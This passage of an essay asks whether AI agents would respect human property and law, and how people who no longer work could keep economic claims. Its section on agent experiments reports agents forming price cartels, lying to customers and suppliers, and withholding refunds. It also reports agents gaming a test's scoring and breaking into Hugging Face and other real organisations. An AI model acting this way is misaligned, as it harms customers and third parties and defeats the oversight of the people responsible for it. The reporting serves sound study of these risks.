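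The violent cases are also hard to apply to an AI economy. Settlers who took land, lords who tied peasants to it and Colombian gangs that raided oil towns were mostly much poorer than an AI economy would be, and what they took made a large difference to them. An economy a thousand times richer than today's could leave every human's property alone and give up only a tiny share of its wealth. It would have less use for people than any past society did, but leaving them unharmed would also take a smaller share of its wealth.

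## Whether today's AI agents keep rules when breaking them pays

Barnett's selfish man keeps the law because he expects to lose by breaking it. Researchers can test directly whether an AI system would reason the same way, which past conquests and civil wars can't show. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated shops, election campaigns and purchasing departments, given them a target, and recorded which rules they broke to reach it. The agents are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools to send emails, place orders and set prices.

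### Running a vending machine

In the best-known of these tests, by the company Andon Labs, agents start with $500 and run a simulated vending machine business. The early agents were too confused to be dishonest. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they weren't, failed to restock the machine and announced that it was closing the business. The model later sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees".

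According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers and late deliveries. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. According to Inc., Andon Labs also caught the model lying to customers about refunds.

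Some newer models have behaved better than their predecessors, and others worse. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 dropped all of its predecessors' tricks except price-fixing, which it did less often. The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It lied to a supplier about having a lower quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices in five Arena runs.

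In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later considered it anyway because it could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids wrongdoing that is easy to detect more than wrongdoing that does the most harm.

Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending test with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also broke 11 truces with rival agents, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money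 because there was no clear penalty.

GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. Fable 5, the only agent in its Arena runs to propose a cartel, finished last. Five or six runs are too few to show that honesty caused the better results, and the winners may have been better at business. The results give some support to Barnett's belief that cheating often fails, but his argument also depends on AIs realising this and stopping, which these agents didn't do.

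Vending-Bench is also a harsh test of his argument. The selfish man has decades of earnings to lose, whereas the agent keeps none of the money it makes. Its vending business also closes after a year, so a good reputation is worth little towards the end.

Some agents also recognise that they are in a test. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic generally accepts such exploitation of a badly built test environment but warns that these environments can be hard to tell from real use. In its own audit, a few days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had rated Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replied that nobody has shown that AI models can separate a benchmark from reality the way people separate video games from life.

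### Lying to win customers

An agent can learn to lie without anybody asking it to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models improved, but they also became less honest:

| What the models competed for | Gain | What came with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | +6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
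| Votes | +4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media engagement | +7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The percentages compare models with their own earlier behaviour, so nearly three times as much disinformation could still be a small amount if the models produced little to begin with. Barnett expects that when cheating works like this, institutions will respond by making honesty advantageous again.

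Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build such an institution in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Their agents wrote product listings for an online marketplace and competed with other sellers. Under this pressure, the agents invented product features in 63–80% of cases, depending on the model, despite being told to be honest. The marketplace couldn't check the claims, so it cut a seller's star rating when customers complained, and a lower rating meant fewer sales.

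Yang and colleagues had to allow for honest sellers who get some complaints by mistake, and for trusted sellers whose lies attract fewer complaints. Their penalty is

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets how harsh the system is. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, forgives the mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, a five-star seller loses roughly 2.7 times as much as a one-star seller for the same excess of complaints. The same problem arises with more capable AIs, because penalties have to grow as lies become harder to catch.

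The agents lied freely when lying had no penalty and much less when it lost them sales, as Barnett would predict. But stating the rating rule in their instructions didn't lead them to reconsider their claims. Yang and colleagues also had to add a short note whenever a seller's rating fell, reminding the seller to think about what it had done. These agents were less consistent than the selfish man in pursuing their own interest. Most human shopkeepers would connect the complaints with their lies without a reminder, and more capable agents may learn to do the same.

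### When breaking a rule has a price

Agents also break rules to meet targets that have nothing to do with competition. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 leading models under pressure to meet performance targets. One model broke no ethical, legal or safety rules, but most broke them in at least a quarter of cases, and the highest rate was 62.8%. Some models later rated their own actions as unethical.

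A penalty should discourage an agent that weighs what it would gain by breaking a rule against what it would lose. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to buy toner cartridges for a company that wanted to save money. A new regulation required the company to use environmentally certified suppliers. Breaking it would save $2,400, because the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one, which also delivered sooner, charged $2,800.

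In one version, the agent learned that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the expected fine is $240, and a purely selfish buyer would break the rule. In another, certification was optional, but an uncertified purchase would probably bring a $7,200 charge. If "probably" means a 60% chance, the expected charge is $4,320, and the same buyer would choose a certified supplier. The table gives the percentage of certified purchases for six of the models.

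| Model | Rule alone | Rule with a small, unlikely fine | Optional, with a large, likely charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |

Mentioning a weak fine made Gemini 3 Flash comply much less often than mentioning no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. But Gemini 3 Flash also judged costs poorly, since it usually bought from uncertified suppliers even when that was likely to cost more. Of the 12 models, only Mistral Small bought fewer certified products when the fine was weak and more when the charge was heavy. GPT-OSS-120B bought certified products every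 time in these three versions, but 96% of the time when its instructions mentioned the regulation but not its requirements.

Across conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and a manager's request to save money could be enough to make an agent break the rule. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so a company that read this reasoning could spot most of the violations.

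Fines look more effective in *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation in which language models played the residents of a country. Crime rose sharply when the agents learned that people rarely got into trouble, and fell to zero when serious consequences were likely. But because the models were playing people, the results may mostly reflect how their training data describes human criminals.

Warning pricing agents that they would be monitored had a modest effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). When told to maximise profit, the agents earned profits 44% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This fell to 28% when they were warned about monitoring and to 19% when they were told to avoid collusion, though the estimates are imprecise. Telling them to avoid collusion didn't help customers, because average prices rose from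 $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. Directly adjusting the model's reasoning process brought profits down almost to the competitive level. That works only while people have access to the model's internal workings and want to change them, and a company that profits from high prices may not want to.

### Do agents punish one another?

Barnett expects powerful AIs to keep each other in check, which requires some of them to punish rule-breakers. Price cartels hurt customers, but they are a useful place to look for such punishment because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the agreed price.

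*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that pricing agents avoid price cuts partly because they "fear" retaliation. The evidence comes from what the agents write and from how their prices follow one another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, note that prices can move together even when each firm considers only its current profit. They therefore copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour with the same rival's behaviour in the original market. If both agents charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that punishes price cuts will soon lower its own price too.

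Only one of the nine pricing models that Tran and Yu tested without special training did so clearly. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and the model learned to keep prices high, so experience can teach an agent to hold back, as Barnett supposes. But when two copies of this model played each other, both charged cartel prices and neither punished a price cut, so either could have gained by undercutting the other.

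Property could be fragile in the same way. AIs might all respect it because they expected to be punished for stealing, even though none of them would punish a thief. They would respect it only until one of them tried stealing and found that it went unpunished.

In other experiments, punishment did less to increase cooperation among AI agents than it does among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares AI agents with people who contribute tokens to a common fund. When players could punish one another, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while the AI agents' fell slightly. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one without enforcement. Agents based on GPT-4o, an older model, joined the group with punishment and cooperated, but models trained to reason at length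 chose the group without enforcement and exploited it. This is some evidence against the idea that smarter AIs will choose to live under law. However, *PAVE* also reports that groups of GPT-4 agents with elected leaders did better than groups without them.

Barnett thinks differences between AIs will make it hard for them to gang up on humans. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) partly supports this, finding that pairs of differing agents are worse at keeping prices high than matched pairs of patient agents. But Barnett relies heavily on AIs differing in intelligence, and a difference in model size alone did little to prevent collusion.

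### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. The Decoder first relayed OpenAI's account that the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

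Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarises what happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent decided that another's activity was malicious and refused to take part.

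So large numbers alone don't stop AI agents from acting together against an outsider. But these agents had similar tasks and came from one company, which made coordination easier than it would be among quadrillions of AIs with different owners. Their goal was also a score rather than anything Hugging Face owned. An agent with no savings and no future customers has little to lose from a break-in, so the case is better evidence of what agents may do for a short-term goal than of how an AI with its own property would treat other owners.

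On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, along with an internal model, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the news agency Anadolu reported. The tests weren't meant to involve those organisations, which makes Fable 5's excuse that its customers were simulated less reassuring.

Most of what the public knows about these break-ins comes from the companies whose agents carried them out. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Critics objected to the restrictive terms of access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Companies choose much of what to disclose, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

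The simulations are easier to count, but some of them also come from companies with something to sell. *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's own experiments with groups of agents led to price-fixing and sabotage. *We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday* (Dumey, November 2026) describes a simulated sale in which most agents kept the rules, one stole a television and another called the police. Dumey works for the technology company World Wide Technology.

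METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the motives behind the worst ones. This could help distinguish agents that follow the rules only to avoid punishment from those that would follow them anyway.

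## Whether ownership, votes and law can protect people who do not work

Nobody can yet count on AI agents to follow rules simply because they value them, so people who stopped working would need some other source of economic power. The most popular suggestion is that they should own capital. Humans own all of it today, and if AI made it far more productive, they could live on the profits, much as landowners used to live on rents.

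Beren Millidge treats the decline of the landed aristocracy as a warning. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small aristocracy in most countries owned the land, which was the main form of capital, and controlled the government. Factories and railways needed huge investments, and the aristocrats had the most to invest. Yet over the next century or two they lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

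### How owners fall behind

Millidge thinks the aristocrats lost partly because they owned farmland rather than factories. Factories earned far more, so a man who began with a loan and one mill could overtake a family with a great estate. AI could likewise make computing power much more profitable than most of what people own now.

An owner who tries to keep up by diversifying through index funds would miss much of the growth in an industrial revolution, because these funds hold companies that are already large and most of the growth comes from new ones. Even today nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley, and the best start-ups may soon need no outside money because they can reinvest their own profits.

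Investors also have to leave some of the gains with whoever runs the business. A feudal landlord knew what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent. He did not know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the profit. Human investors would know just as little about businesses that AIs had invented. If AIs could own property, they would save and reinvest the profits that investors failed to claim.

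Suppose humans own everything at the start and the economy doubles every few years, but AIs keep half of what human capital earns. Human wealth then grows by half each time the economy doubles, so the human share shrinks by a quarter. After ten doublings, people are about 58 times as rich but own less than 6% of the economy. If people also spent some of their returns while the AIs reinvested everything, the human share would shrink faster.

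People might lose control of companies while they still own most of the shares. Shareholders rarely know much about what happens inside a large company, and someone who owns a little of a thousand companies has no reason to study any one of them. In practice, shareholders can stop only the worst abuses. They could have even less control over AI managers, which would be quicker and better informed than today's managers.

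Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than now during a transition lasting decades or centuries, and would keep political power on Earth longer than they keep economic power.

One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that nobles were about 2% of Europeans in the eighteenth century, and that very few of their descendants now live off land. Both may be right, because the families people still recognise as aristocratic are mostly the ones that kept their money.

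A third reader pointed out that the argument depends on managers being disloyal. If engineers could make AIs serve their owners faithfully without making them less competitive, someone who owned a millionth of the capital would have a millionth of the economy's AI workers looking after their interests. Aristocrats had no mill managers this loyal. Millidge's case is therefore strong if AIs have goals of their own and much weaker otherwise.

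Barnett commented that he agreed with nearly all of Millidge's main points. He thinks the aristocrats might have delayed industrialisation for several decades, but they had no common interest in doing so. He hopes people will come to care about AIs and mind less about sharing control with them. A critic called this surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and asked whether the AIs would care about humans in return. Barnett's comparison doesn't resolve this, because the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who still needed workers, soldiers and voters.

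### Most people own very little

Ownership would protect only people who own assets. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half keeps about half of its wealth in housing, and a cheap house is of no use in making chips or robots.

Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people bought more hammers, each extra hammer earned less and workers who could use hammers became more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this check on inequality, and the gap between the biggest savers' fortunes and everyone else's could grow indefinitely.

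Small investors might also miss the best opportunities. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and ordinary savers usually can't buy into them. Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive, but this approach would no longer help once workers weren't needed.

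Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality within bounds. It has to be global because investors can otherwise send new money to a low-tax country. An investor who does this will have twice as much capital there as in the higher-tax country after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at most at a 100% return. The low-tax country could soon grow so large that others would not dare to impose sanctions on it.

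Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about voters. They argue that while democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because governments won't need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. Some scholars expect democracy to fail once workers lose their economic power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also get power from their ability to cause damage, and that AI may spread this ability widely. They compare keeping political power to keeping fit after jobs stopped providing exercise, when people could go to the gym instead of returning to farm work.

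Someone who threatens to release a virus endangers the people he wants to help and gives the government a strong reason to watch everyone. Votes seem to offer better protection than threats, but they work only while officials and the armed forces respect the result.

### Ben Thompson's doubt

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that this world could exist. He finds it odd that AI could acquire such fantastic abilities and still obey humans and the property law of 2025. Losing control of AI seems more realistic to him. He adds that if AI did bring such abundance, people's ideas about property would probably change a great deal.

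His doubt applies to Barnett's retired shareholders as much as to Trammell and Patel's trillionaires, since both need others to respect their ownership of shares. That doesn't mean others will refuse. Property law has survived steam engines and computers, and engineers may succeed in making AI obedient. But anyone who expects to live on dividends from a fully automated economy is relying on them to succeed.

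Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they satisfied every material desire. Ownership would matter because the owners decide what the robots make and who gets it. A factory able to feed a whole city still feeds only the people its owner sells or gives food to. Some things, such as houses by a particular lake, would also stay scarce even if the owners were generous.

### How people could lose everything legally

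Even perfect respect for property law wouldn't be enough to protect people who do not work, because AI companies could outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Farmers who sold their fields would do well, but people who needed the food and had never owned the fields would lose out. This has already happened on a small scale with electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that one Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

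Taxes could force out owners as well as tenants. In one online debate, a critic of Barnett's view suggested that AIs could vote for land taxes too high for humans to pay. Suppose the carpenter's workshop stands on a plot that could earn a data centre $500 a day. A tax of 20% of that amount, or $100 a day, would force him to sell, because he has only $60 a day left after living expenses.

The carpenter might not mind, because a buyer would still make $400 a day from the plot after tax and, at a 5% return, would pay about $2.9 million for it. But if the tax took the whole $500, nobody would pay anything for the plot, and he would lose it and get no money. Economists like taxing land because owners can't move it abroad, but that also means owners can't avoid the tax if a government stops caring whether they can pay.

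Another critic listed methods that companies already use: manipulative advertising, contracts with small print, and lobbying to rewrite the law. Much of the damage would look ordinary. If a woman of 30 lets an AI manage her savings for a fee of 2% a year, and the investments earn 5%, by 70 she will have less than half of what she would have had without the fee. Courts can strike down some unfair contracts, and she could hire another AI to read the small print, but it would have to be loyal to her and about as clever as the AI that wrote the contract.

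### What it would cost to support everyone

Barnett's answer to such cases is that an automated economy would be rich enough to provide for everybody easily. Let N be the number of people, c the yearly cost of keeping one of them, and Y the economy's yearly output. The share of output needed to support everyone is

s = N × c / Y

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people who each need $50 a day, supporting everyone takes about $1.8 trillion a year. If the country's annual output is $9 trillion, that is a fifth of output. If output grows 500-fold and living costs stay the same, the share falls to 0.04%.

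Living costs may rise, though. Suppose $5 of the $50 pays for land, and rents rise as fast as output, as they do in Barnett's formula. Supporting each person then costs $2,545 a day, and supporting everyone takes about 2% of output. However much the economy grows, the share can't fall below 2%, because the cost of land grows with it. So Barnett is right that support would be affordable, but it might never become a negligible share of output.

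A low cost doesn't give anyone a reason to pay it, as Yudkowsky's $77 example showed. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, and most have never done so. The same countries spend far more on their own pensioners, who cost more to support than poor foreigners but have votes and legal claims. The remaining proposals therefore try to give people similar claims, or to limit what AIs and their owners can do.

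### Public funds and shares for everyone

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay people from the returns. It has a clear advantage over a fixed benefit, because it would gain value when AI took people's wages. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) sets out the main terms of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* discusses a smaller plan by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces the company's own fund.

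| Plan | Stake | Who would control it | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each covered AI company | A seven-member federal commission | Bill before Congress in August |
| Altman's plan | 5% of the largest AI companies | The US government | Proposal |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more later | Anthropic | Announced 18 October, subject to stockholder approval |

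None of these would support people at today's share prices. Hill and Menke value Altman's 5% at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the rest gained 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years, or about $400 a year for each American, and have no shares left. Half of the same companies would be worth about $8 trillion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $1,200 a year indefinitely. To cover $50 a day, the shares would have to become more than fifteen times as valuable, which might well happen if AI did all the work.

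Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per Norwegian. But paying out 3% a year would give each person only about $32 a day, and Norway took decades to build the fund.

A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it regulated the industry strictly. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* describes a related problem. The Trump administration has acquired or announced stakes in 41 companies, though most of the deals are not yet complete. If the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier, it has a reason to buy from that supplier even when a rival offers a better price.

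Sanders's bill would also give the government votes and seats on company boards, which partly addresses Millidge's worry about owners without control. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer of shares under the Constitution. Courts might then block the bill by enforcing the same protection against government seizure that people who hope to live on shares would need.

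Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add 2% to its fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the increases compounded, the company grew tenfold and the board made every addition, the fund would hold 15%. The company hasn't disclosed the baseline, who would be eligible or when the fund would pay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. Until it does, displaced workers can't claim anything from the fund.

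Giving shares directly to individuals would make them less dependent on a fund's managers, but it would also let them sell the shares. Someone who gambled away his shares in an automated economy could never earn them back, so Trammell and Patel suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people spend their capital. Banning shareholders from selling would make them safer from swindlers and their own mistakes, but would give them less control over what they own.

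### Taxes on AI use

Governments could instead tax AI as people use it. At a rate of 10%, the token tax in *Position* would raise 10 cents for each dollar a customer spends on AI. Cloud companies, which already record how much computing their customers use, would check the AI companies' figures. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without data centres would also get some.

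At that rate, paying 340 million Americans $50 a day would require about $62 trillion of taxable AI services a year, more than twice total American personal income today. *Position* would also exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. That exemption would cover nearly everything in the economy Drago and Laine fear, where AI companies sell mostly to one another, though *Position* limits its proposal to a period when humans are still the main consumers. People who run AI on their own machines could also avoid the tax, since no cloud company would be measuring their use.

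In late 2026 the token tax was still a research proposal, but taxes on AI's physical infrastructure were further along. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, while Senators Mark Kelly and Elizabeth Warren have proposed federal charges on technology firms. Electricity is easy to measure, but a company can build its next data centre in a cheaper state or abroad. Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes, but a simple majority can also repeal it.

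### Limits on copying

A limit on the number of AI workers would affect wages directly. In the toy economy with 100 acres, letting the number of workers grow to 10,000 cut the wage from 0.5 to 0.05. A legal limit of 400 workers would keep the wage at 0.25. But it would also hold output at 200 instead of 1,000, so a country without a limit could be five times as rich. Every company would want an exception to the limit.

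Officials would also need to know what to count. In a hypothetical case from *How to Count AIs*, a man asks an AI agent to improve his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents, some of which vanish afterwards. Months later, nobody can tell the FBI which one broke into a defence contractor's network. Counting chips may be easier than counting AI workers, though better software would let the same chips do more work.

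*How to Count AIs* proposes requiring AIs to do important business through registered companies that AIs run and identifiable humans own. A company would need a digital certificate to make a contract or spend money. This wouldn't by itself limit the number of AIs, but the law could tie a company's size to its record of good behaviour. The owners might let their AIs spend some of the profits on the AIs' own goals to keep them working well. Millidge expects wealth to pass from humans to AIs in this way.

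The registry was a proposal in 2026. The paper cites a legal precedent in Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations governed by software.

Millidge's own remedy is stricter. He would prevent AIs from becoming independent populations that copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, but allow AIs that do limited tasks under human control. He thinks companies have little reason to build independent AIs. A reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who needs constant instructions. If the reader is right, the ban would have to withstand strong commercial pressure.

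### AIs that follow the law

Engineers could also try to build obedience to law into the AI itself. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues on designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order, even from its owner and when it was sure nobody would catch it. It would be safer than Barnett's selfish man, who obeys the law only while he fears the consequences. A president would find it harder to stage a coup if every military robot refused to take part.

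The agents in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing tests were much less dependable than that. But they were ordinary commercial models, and agents built specifically to follow the law might do much better.

But an AI that always obeys the law would still do whatever the law permits, so the more reliably AIs obey, the more people's protection depends on who writes the law. Such an AI wouldn't steal the widow's flat, but it could draft the bill that abolished her pension or calculate the land tax that made her sell.

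### Settling claims while workers can still bargain

People could try to secure their claims before they need them. Workers can still strike, and governments still depend on their taxes, so workers could demand a lasting share of the economy in return for accepting automation. *Position* recommends introducing its tax early for this reason.

The form of the claim would matter as much as its size. In the imaginary country of 100 million people, a guarantee of $50 a day would be comfortable today but would buy almost nothing after rents had risen 500-fold. A right to 5% of the country's output would be far too little now, when people need 20%, but more than twice what they would need later. People would therefore want a fixed payment during the transition and a share of output afterwards.

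As Fearon found with peace treaties, the side that grows stronger can later break a promise to protect people who do not work. Putting the promise in a constitution makes it harder to break, since repeal usually takes more than one vote and everyone can see it coming, but judges and police must still be willing to enforce it.

The American plans of late 2026 leave future decision-makers a good deal of freedom. A later Congress could repeal Sanders's law if it ever passed, Altman's fund would run out, and Anthropic's board could decide on each addition separately. In Stratechery, by contrast, Thompson sees no need to act before AI takes off, especially while the industry needs so much investment, and he expects people to keep inventing new jobs for one another. If he is right, an early tax could slow useful investment to solve a problem that never arises. A country that waited for wages to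 fall would know much better what it had to guarantee, but its workers would have less power to insist on those guarantees.
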